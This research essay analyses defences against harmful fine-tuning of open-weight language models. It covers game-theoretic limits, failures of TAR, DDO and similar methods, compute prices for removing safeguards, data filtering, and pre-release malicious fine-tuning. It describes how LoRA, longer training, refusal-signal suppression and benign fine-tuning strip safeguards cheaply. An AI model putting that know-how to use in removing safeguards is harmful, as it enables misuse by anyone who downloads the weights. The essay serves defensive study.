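- **Payoffs.** One attacker may want a model that agrees to anything, while another wants accurate answers on a single subject. The developer doesn't know how common each kind is, or how much lost ability each would accept.
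- **Best reply.** Even for a known type of attack, the developer can only approximate the most damaging settings and how they would change with the defence.
- **Randomisation.** The developer can choose among defences at random, but the attacker sees the result before replying.

Meeting all four conditions would still not guarantee an advantage. Suppose the attacker wants as much harm as possible and the defender wants as little as possible. When interests are exactly opposed like this, a leader who can randomise does as well as in a game where both sides choose at once, but no better. Without randomisation, moving first can only hurt or make no difference:

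$$\min_\theta \max_a H\big(a(\theta)\big) \;\ge\; \max_a \min_\theta H\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

The left side is the harm when the defender moves first, and the right side is the harm when the attacker does. Developers publish weights for other reasons, and moving first is a disadvantage that comes with publishing them.

### Why a simulated attacker gives an optimistic answer

Let $S$ be the set of attacks that the defender simulates, which is a small part of the full set $\mathcal{A}_B$. For any published weights,

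$$\operatorname*{mean}_{a \in S} H\big(a(\theta)\big) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} H\big(a(\theta)\big) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B} H\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

The average result across attacks cannot exceed the worst case, and adding more attacks can only raise the worst case or leave it unchanged. The invented example below shows how this can mislead a defender. Its numbers are the percentage of harmful requests that a model fulfils after each attack.

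| | Short fine-tuning | LoRA | Long fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 10 | 15 | 90 |
| Defence B | 30 | 35 | 60 |

A defender who simulates only short fine-tuning and LoRA expects at most 15% of harmful requests to succeed against defence A and 35% against defence B, so the defender publishes A. The attacker fine-tunes for longer and succeeds on 90% of them. Defence B would have limited the attacker to 60%.

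The defender has made two errors here. The forecast was too low, and the choice itself was worse than the alternative. Write $\theta_S$ for the weights that do best against the simulated attacks and $\theta^*$ for the weights that do best against all attacks. Then

$$\max_{a\in S} H\big(a(\theta_S)\big) \le \max_{a\in S} H\big(a(\theta^*)\big) \le \max_{a\in \mathcal{A}_B} H\big(a(\theta^*)\big) \le \max_{a\in \mathcal{A}_B} H\big(a(\theta_S)\big)$$

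In the example, these four values are 15, 35, 60 and 90. The defender's forecast can never be higher than the best available result, and the actual result can never be better than that best available result.

Simulating the long attack as well solves the problem only if the defender compares defences by their worst case. Averaged over all three attacks, A scores 38.3 and B scores 41.7, so a defender who minimises the average still chooses A. TAR minimises an average of this kind. If the other two attacks are equally common, the average favours B only when the long attack makes up more than 40% of the simulations.

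The inequality assumes that a real attacker could run every simulated attack. This may not be true of AntiDote's prompt-by-prompt patches, so its simulated harm could be higher than the real harm. The inequality also applies to testing after training. The worst result any evaluation finds is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, so a defence can pass 26 tests and still fail another.

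### Published weights cannot be hidden or recalled

Randomising helps a leader who can keep the outcome secret. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes security games, in which a defender has too few patrols to cover every target. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such models to plan patrols. An attacker may learn how often a patrol visits each terminal, but not where it will be today.

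Suppose a developer has two defences, and each holds one attack to 10% but lets a second attack reach 90%. The two defences are weak against different attacks. If the developer tosses a coin and the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing the result, either attack succeeds 50% of the time on average. If the developer publishes the weights, the attacker can try both attacks on separate copies and keep the better result, which is 90% whichever way the coin landed. In general, if the developer publishes weights $\theta$ with probability $q(\theta)$,

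$$\max_a \sum_\theta q(\theta)\, H\big(a(\theta)\big) \;\le\; \sum_\theta q(\theta)\, \max_a H\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

The left side describes the patrols and the right side describes published weights. The right side is an average of worst cases, so it can't be lower than the worst case of the best single defence, and the developer gains nothing by randomising.

Kim and colleagues propose security games for other parts of AI safety, such as deciding which training data to audit and where to assign reviewers before a model is deployed. Randomisation can work there because the defender doesn't have to reveal which items it will check. Even in these settings, they list estimating the payoffs as a main difficulty.

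A patrol schedule can also change tomorrow. With published weights, the defence stays fixed while knowledge of attacks grows. If $K_t$ is the set of attacks that people know about at time $t$, the worst known result for a given model,

$$W_t(\theta) = \max_{a \in K_t} H\big(a(\theta)\big)$$

can rise over time but can never fall. TAR appeared in August 2024, and Qi and colleagues published their attacks on it in December. A company that had used TAR on a product in August would have had no way to repair the copies that people had already downloaded.

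### Which mistakes caused the failures?

A simulated attacker can be a poor stand-in for a real one in three ways. The defender may simulate too few kinds of attack. The defender may solve the inner problem badly, either by simulating the right kind of attack with poor settings or by miscalculating how the attack would respond to a change in the defence. Or the defender may be wrong about what the attacker wants, in which case even a perfect solution to the training problem would not stop the attacker.

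TAR's early weakness to a mixture of hazardous and harmless text is the best evidence that some failures come from simulating too few attacks, because it mostly disappeared once the developers simulated that kind of attack. TAR's failure against LoRA looks similar, but Tamirisa and colleagues did not report whether simulating LoRA attacks during training reduced it. PATCHER's weak protection against harmful data from an unfamiliar source also fits this explanation.

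The attacks with a gentler start that Qi and colleagues used against TAR are harder to classify. They could have succeeded because TAR's developers left out a type of attack. The developers could just as easily have simulated the right type badly, since a competent attacker whose training run breaks down would lower the learning rate and try again. The classification depends partly on whether a new learning-rate schedule counts as a new attack or as a better setting for an old one. Retraining TAR against attackers that tune their own schedules would show whether the weakness can be repaired.

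It is also unclear how much the first-order approximation weakens TAR and PATCHER. A fair test would be to train the same defence with the exact gradient and with the approximate one, then attack both versions. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a defence fails under a long attack because of the approximation, because the simulated attack was too short, or because no useful weights would survive.

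The cause of Booster's and CTRAP's failures under a longer attack is just as hard to identify, because the experiment did not vary the length of the simulation. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier advice to check whether an attack has run long enough by doubling the number of iterations and confirming that the attack gets no stronger. A defender could apply the same check to the simulated attacker, although passing it would not rule out a stronger attack of another kind.

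Kuo and colleagues' attacks on TAR and SEAM got past refusals without teaching the model anything, which is the clearest case of a defence built on a wrong view of the attacker. RepNoise failed in a related way when fine-tuning on harmless examples brought back harmful behaviour.

These failures could also count as missing attacks, since the defenders had left out whole methods. But Kuo and colleagues tested a repair that simulated the more effective attack, and it helped much less than patching the mixed-text attack had helped TAR. This gives some reason to think that missing attacks are not the whole problem, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two tests used different defences and safeguards.

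Better game theory would not have prevented the contaminated data or the software error in the first version of TAR, because neither had anything to do with the attacker model.

### Can the defender simulate more attacks?

Defenders can reply that these failures are a reason to simulate a wider set of attacks, as Tamirisa and colleagues and the PATCHER paper both argue. The mixed-text test supports this argument, because the protection carried over to a longer attack of the same type.

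Simulating more attacks makes the forecast less optimistic for any given set of weights, but it doesn't guarantee a better choice of weights. Suppose three attacks succeed 10%, 50% and 60% of the time against defence C, and 20%, 30% and 90% of the time against defence D. A defender who simulates only the first attack chooses C, whose true worst case is 60%. A defender who simulates the first two chooses D, because its worst simulated result is 30% rather than 50%. That choice makes the second attack less successful but raises the true worst case to 90%.

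This example was designed to fail, and real attacks are often similar enough that protection against some also works against others. But a defender can't tell from the simulated results alone whether it will. Testing on attacks kept out of training helps, as long as the developers don't use those tests to improve the defence. If they do, those attacks effectively become part of the simulated set, and the developers need new ones for testing.

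Training length is particularly hard to cover. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a durable defence cannot rely on out-training the attacker, because the attacker chooses the training budget after release. Even if the defender simulates 3,000 steps instead of 300, the attacker can train for longer. The defender therefore needs protection that carries over to attacks longer than those simulated. MLAC achieved this on a very small model, but none of the later results show protection lasting indefinitely on a large language model.

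One set of weights may also be unable to resist all the attacks while remaining useful. Each added attack is another requirement on the same model, so the best achievable worst case can only stay the same or get worse. In the example with defences A and B, it rises from 15% to 60% when the defender adds long fine-tuning. A developer might find that no model above the capability floor meets an acceptable limit, which would still be useful to know before release.

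### Decoy Direction Optimization and the attacker's payoff

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, September 2026) presents a defence, DDO, with an explicit model of what the attacker wants. It protects refusals against attackers who estimate a model's internal refusal signal and suppress it. DDO edits a small number of neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a strong decoy signal. The attacker's estimate then mostly picks up the decoy, so suppressing the estimated signal leaves the refusals in place. DDO is intended to make the published weights misleading, which is one way to hide information from an attacker who can see all of them.

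Muhamed and colleagues describe the interaction as a Stackelberg game. For weights $\theta$ and attack $a$, the attacker's payoff is

$$u(\theta,a) = \text{ASR}(\theta,a) - \lambda\,\big[\tau - U(\theta,a)\big]_+ - c(a)$$

Here $U(\theta,a)$ measures how useful the attacked model is, $\tau$ is the usefulness the attacker wants, and $c(a)$ measures the resources the attack takes. The bracket equals the shortfall if usefulness is below $\tau$, and zero otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker minds a shortfall. The attacker may prefer an attack that works fairly well to one that works better but takes more resources.

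The defender allows for every attack that gives the attacker the highest payoff. Let $BR(\theta)$ be the set of these best replies. The defender solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{a \in BR(\theta)} \Big( \text{ASR}(\theta,a) + \mu\big[\tau_D - U(\theta)\big]_+ + C_D(\theta) \Big)$$

where $U(\theta)$ is the usefulness of the unattacked model, $\tau_D$ is the level that the defender wants to keep, $\mu$ is the penalty for falling short, and $C_D$ is the cost of editing the model. The inner maximum makes the defender a pessimistic leader, who plans for the worst of any tied replies. Ties matter in this game, because a mild, cheap attack and a harmful, expensive one can have the same payoff.

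The paper also defines a simpler measure, the highest attack success rate among attacks that leave the model useful enough:

$$\text{CC-ASR}_\tau(\theta) = \max_{a:\; U(\theta,a) \ge \tau} \text{ASR}(\theta,a)$$

To test defences against an attacker who adapts, Muhamed and colleagues repeated the estimate up to eight times on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, suppressing another signal each round. They reported the success rate and the MT-Bench score, out of 10, after every round. The rates below come from applying the measure to those figures. RepBend is another defence that changes how a model represents harmful prompts.

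| | MT-Bench of at least 5 | At least 6 | At least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Representation rerouting | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| RepBend | 58% | 58% | 43% |
| ReFAT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DDO | 65% | 65% | 28% |
| DDO, separately tuned | 66% | 52% | 31% |

The ranking of the defences depends on the lowest score the attacker will accept. RepBend does better than the main version of DDO if the attacker will accept a 6, but DDO does much better if the attacker insists on a 7. The model shows that a developer would need to know real attackers' thresholds and costs, which Muhamed and colleagues do not estimate.

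ReFAT's zeros show why it helps to consider the attacked model's usefulness. An attack on ReFAT reached a 60% success rate, but the attacked model scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench, so it would be little use to most attackers. However, ReFAT also makes the model less useful to honest users. Even before any attack, the defended model fully answered only 60.4% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model.

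Against an attacker who estimates the signal only once, DDO cut the average attack success rate on the same Llama model from 85.1% to 1.8%, and kept it below 10% on all six model families in the main comparison. An automated search that edits the weights was more successful, reaching 18%, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model and 1.3% on RepBend. These results support the claim that a decoy can defeat a fixed attack, but an adaptive attacker can remove much of that protection, as the 65% success rate after repeated estimates shows.

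The paper's rule for when an attacker should stop seems too favourable to the defender. Under this rule, the attacker continues only if the next round's gain outweighs its drawbacks, including any loss of usefulness. Against DDO, the success rate rose by only one percentage point between the third and fourth rounds, then jumped from 29% to 65% in the fifth. An attacker who looked only one round ahead might stop too early, but a real attacker can run all eight rounds in about 15 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor and keep the best result.

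DDO's training also doesn't solve the game in the equations. It minimises a loss that combines refusals, ordinary answers and resistance to a simulated attacker who estimates the signal and suppresses it. This loss omits the attacker's threshold $\tau$ and cost $c(a)$. The restricted-follower problem therefore remains, even though the written model allows a much wider range of replies.

A theorem in the paper shows why covering more attacks can weaken each protection. If the total strength of the decoys is limited to $B$, the $k$th strongest independent decoy signal can have a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$. Four equally strong decoys can therefore each be at most half as strong as a single decoy could be. In the experiments, an attack that suppressed one signal succeeded 10% of the time with one decoy per layer, 27% with four and 14% with eight. These results do not follow the theorem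 neatly, which is unsurprising because the theorem limits signal strength and does not directly predict attack success.

Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the model from before DDO. This is reasonable if the developer applies DDO before the first release, but it would not hold for the models in their experiments, because anyone can download the originals. The game also has a single attacker, who bears the full cost $c(a)$ of the attack. In practice, others can download the modified model, and the paper cites an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight checkpoints with modified safeguards. The cost may therefore matter to the person who makes the first modified copy but hardly at all to the people who use it.

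The experiments leave out gradient-based fine-tuning. Muhamed and colleagues argue that ready-made tools for suppressing refusals are the more common threat, so this limit is sensible for their purpose. But their game would have to include fine-tuning among the possible attacks before its solution could show how well a published model would resist an attacker free to choose any method.

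## Is a higher price for the attacker worth having, and what else raises it?

Defenders can argue that a safeguard is worth having even if it will eventually fail, because the effort of removing it will deter some attackers. Qi and colleagues accept that defences such as TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases. Casper and colleagues think practical defences can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. Committing to a defence before the attacker acts does not guarantee the developer any protection, so deterring some attackers may be the most that defenders can claim.

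### What it costs to remove a safeguard

Papers usually measure resistance in training steps, but a step has no fixed price. Its cost depends on the size of the model and on how many tokens the attacker processes. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens costs roughly

$$\text{price} \approx \frac{6ND}{F}\times r$$

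where $F$ is the number of operations that one graphics processor performs in an hour and $r$ is its hourly rent. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, use figures that work out at about 1.2 exaFLOPs, or 1.2 billion billion operations, per hour for an H100 processor that rents for $4 an hour.

The table applies those figures to a model with 8 billion parameters, the size TAR's developers used. Qi and colleagues' most reliable attack on TAR ran for 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step. The table assumes 2,048 tokens per example.

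| Attack | Tokens | Computing power | H100-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps, 64 examples each | 66 million | 3.1 exaFLOPs | 2.6 | $10 |
| 1,000 steps, 64 examples each | 131 million | 6.3 exaFLOPs | 5.2 | $21 |
| 10,000 steps, 16 examples each | 328 million | 15.7 exaFLOPs | 13 | $52 |
| 10,000 steps, 64 examples each | 1.3 billion | 63 exaFLOPs | 52 | $210 |

These prices are for a single run that uses the hardware efficiently. An attacker who ran 40 trials of the 1,000-step attack, the most *TamperBench* allowed for each attack, would pay about $840, which many individuals could afford.

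A post on an online forum estimates that 10,000 fine-tuning steps on a model with about 7 billion parameters cost roughly $200. The estimate refers to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' (2025) attacks on their own models in *Deep Ignorance*, which took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues take that time to be the total for four runs, and put one full-parameter run at close to 10 H200-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The formula supports the lower figure, since training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs, or 10.5 hours at the H100's speed. The forum estimate is therefore about four times too high for one run, but close to the $170 that all four would cost.

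Removing refusals can cost even less relative to the model's size. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing power.

Data may cost more than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training data. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who has to teach the model something it doesn't know, but a much smaller one if the model still has the knowledge. Qi and colleagues revived harmful behaviour in the RepNoise model with 100 harmless examples, which cost almost nothing to collect.

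The price also falls after release, because the weights stay the same while computing gets cheaper. The forum post assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. At that rate, removing a safeguard would have to cost about $27,000 at release to still cost $10,000 three years later. That is about 1,300 times the price of the 1,000-step attack in the table.

### One paying attacker may be enough

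Once an attacker publishes a model with its safeguard removed, others can use it without paying for the attack themselves. If the attack costs $840 and 1,000 people use the result, that is 84 cents per person. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

A safeguard can therefore deter most attackers and still not stop someone from publishing a copy of the model without it. Suppose 1,000 people are able to remove the safeguard, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of doing so and publishing the result. By the formula used earlier for repeated attacks, the chance that at least one such copy appears is 99.3%. If a better defence deters half of the people who would have published a copy, the chance falls only to 91.8%. To bring it below 10%, the defence would have to deter about 98% of them.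 Real attackers do not decide independently, so these figures are only illustrative.

The argument is weaker for hazardous knowledge than for refusals. Many people want a model that never refuses, often for harmless reasons, and have no reason to hide the result. Someone who has trained a model to help with a biological weapon may prefer to keep it private, and a hosting platform has a stronger reason to take it down. But Casper and colleagues note that these platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

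Each new model needs a new attack, so a safeguard that is expensive to remove might also delay the first copy without it by days or weeks. An attack currently takes $21 and five hours of computing, which does not suggest a long delay.

Republishing a model without its safeguard matters less when the aim is to prevent accidents. An honest user who fine-tunes a model on company documents isn't looking for such a copy, and may not notice that fine-tuning has removed the safeguard. Qi and colleagues argue that a defence against such accidents is useful even if it fails against a determined attacker.

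Any benefit has to be weighed against the harm the defence does to honest users. TAR's biosecurity model could barely do school mathematics, and everyone who used it would be affected. A single attacker, meanwhile, could pay $21 for an attack and share the result, although the attack would not necessarily restore the lost abilities.

### Rating a model like a safe

Buyers of safes accept limited protection because the rating makes the limits clear. Qi and colleagues suggest treating safeguards in the same way, using the TL-15 rating as their example. According to a retailer's guide, American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled attackers use a fixed range of tools, and the clock runs only while they are using them. The safe passes if, within 15 minutes, they neither open the door nor make a hole of at least 6 square inches. Under the standard from the testing organisation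 UL (2009), TL-15 covers attacks on the door and front face, TL-15X6 covers attacks on the door and body, and other classes add torches or explosives.

A comparable claim about a model would have to specify the same things:

| | TL-15 safe | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Two skilled testers | Experts who know how the defence works and adapt their attacks to it |
| Tools | A fixed range, including drills up to half an inch across | Named ways of changing the weights, and the data allowed for each |
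| Budget | 15 minutes of working time | Total tokens and computing power, including failed runs |
| Failure | An open door or a hole of a set size | A set level of harmfulness or hazardous knowledge, with general ability above a set floor |
| Coverage | The door and front face | Named subjects or kinds of request |

For example, a developer might claim that five expert teams, each with 500 H100-hours and 100 million tokens of biology text, failed to raise WMDP biosecurity accuracy above 35% by LoRA or full-parameter fine-tuning. The claim that a model "resists hundreds of steps" omits most of these details. Qi and colleagues also want developers to repeat attacks with different random seeds and to search thoroughly across all the tools they allow. TAR's biosecurity model would fail such a test because it is vulnerable to LoRA.

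A rating would be less useful for a model than it is for a safe. Fifteen minutes of resistance helps the owner of a safe because an alarm may bring someone before the burglar gets in, but nobody interrupts an attacker who has downloaded a model. A burglar also has to spend another 15 minutes on the next safe, while an attacker who has broken one copy of a model can share the result with everyone. A rating would still help developers compare defences and would expose exaggerated claims, but it would need a date, since a model that passes this year may fail against next year's methods.

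### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

A developer can also make harmful fine-tuning take more work by keeping hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For the filter, they used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. They kept every training document with fewer than two of these terms.

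O'Brien and colleagues tried two ways of handling flagged documents. The stronger filter removed all of them, 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests.

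O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the same hazardous-topic documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, using both LoRA and full-parameter training. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times better than models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions.

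Unlike training against a simulated attacker, filtering doesn't require the developer to guess the attacker's optimiser, learning rate or number of steps, because the attacker has to supply knowledge that the weights lack whatever the method of attack. But the developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before pretraining, and can't apply filtering to a finished model without training it again.

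Someone who has the data can still remove the protection cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues think the 10,000-step attack, which costs $50 by the calculation above, is enough to reverse the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more, so they put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining data.

Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. This matters for models that can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. Adding representation rerouting made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination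 of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

Filtering the training data doesn't seem to make refusals harder to remove either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for a general willingness to comply, which it can learn from almost anything.

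### Combined defences and larger models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of filtering combined with TAR-style training. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out because it was expensive, delicate and damaging to fluency. They instead combined filtering with representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, whose simulated attacker does not fine-tune the weights. The combination resisted both prompts containing worked examples and attacks on the activations better than filtering alone did, but it resisted fine-tuning at most slightly better.

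The closest newer test is of a method that suppresses knowledge during pretraining without simulating an attacker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text an attacker needed to bring the model's prediction loss on such text to that of a model trained on unfiltered data. The third column of the table shows filtering followed by RMU, an unlearning method that developers apply after pretraining.

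| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, an encouraging trend. But fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens cost only about 4 cents. Restoring useful medical knowledge may be harder than matching the prediction loss, and at the end of a longer attack the suppressed models did remain worse on medical questions than those with filtering alone. Even a much larger multiple would leave the price tiny at this scale, though, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in models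 hundreds of times larger.

Maiwald and colleagues measured how model size affects the compute needed to undo data filtering in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on the removed families until they predicted viral sequences as well as models trained on unfiltered data. Recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs with 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 with 650 million, and 14 to 24 with 3 billion. Compute for the largest model costs between $47 and $79.

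Part of that increase would occur with any safeguard, because processing a token takes more compute in a larger model. The formula above gives roughly a billion tokens for each of the two largest models. The attack was more expensive on the larger one, but there is no clear sign that the safeguard itself was harder to undo.

Larger size did not visibly protect models' refusals. *TamperBench* attacked two larger models using LoRA with 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 for harmfulness, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83. Neither had a special defence against tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR at only one size, so their results don't show whether its resistance would grow in a larger model.

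### Estimating the attacker's best reply before release

A developer can also assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what an attacker would gain. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It estimates the most harm an attacker could do by fine-tuning a finished set of weights. The developer then decides whether that harm is low enough to publish the weights or whether to withhold them, which is the only defence a downloader can't undo.

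Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has expert skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who cannot train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is about 20,000 times the price of the attack on the filtered models. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. One run rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. Other runs trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to use a web browser for biology problems and to solve 264 computer-security challenges.

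The biology training helped a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by only a single point on that one. It was generally the strongest open-weight model on those tests, but usually by a small margin. The security training made little difference. Neither o3 nor any version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

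According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The study also gives reason to doubt that mild filtering works. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant text, which may explain why their filter worked better.

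Malicious fine-tuning tests a limited set of attacks, so it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools fairly simple. They also did not try further pre-training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which is the obvious attack on a filtered model. The estimate is still more informative than a test of the published weights alone. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

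The decision also depended heavily on how much gpt-oss added to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models they used for comparison, which probably made those models look weaker than they were. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.
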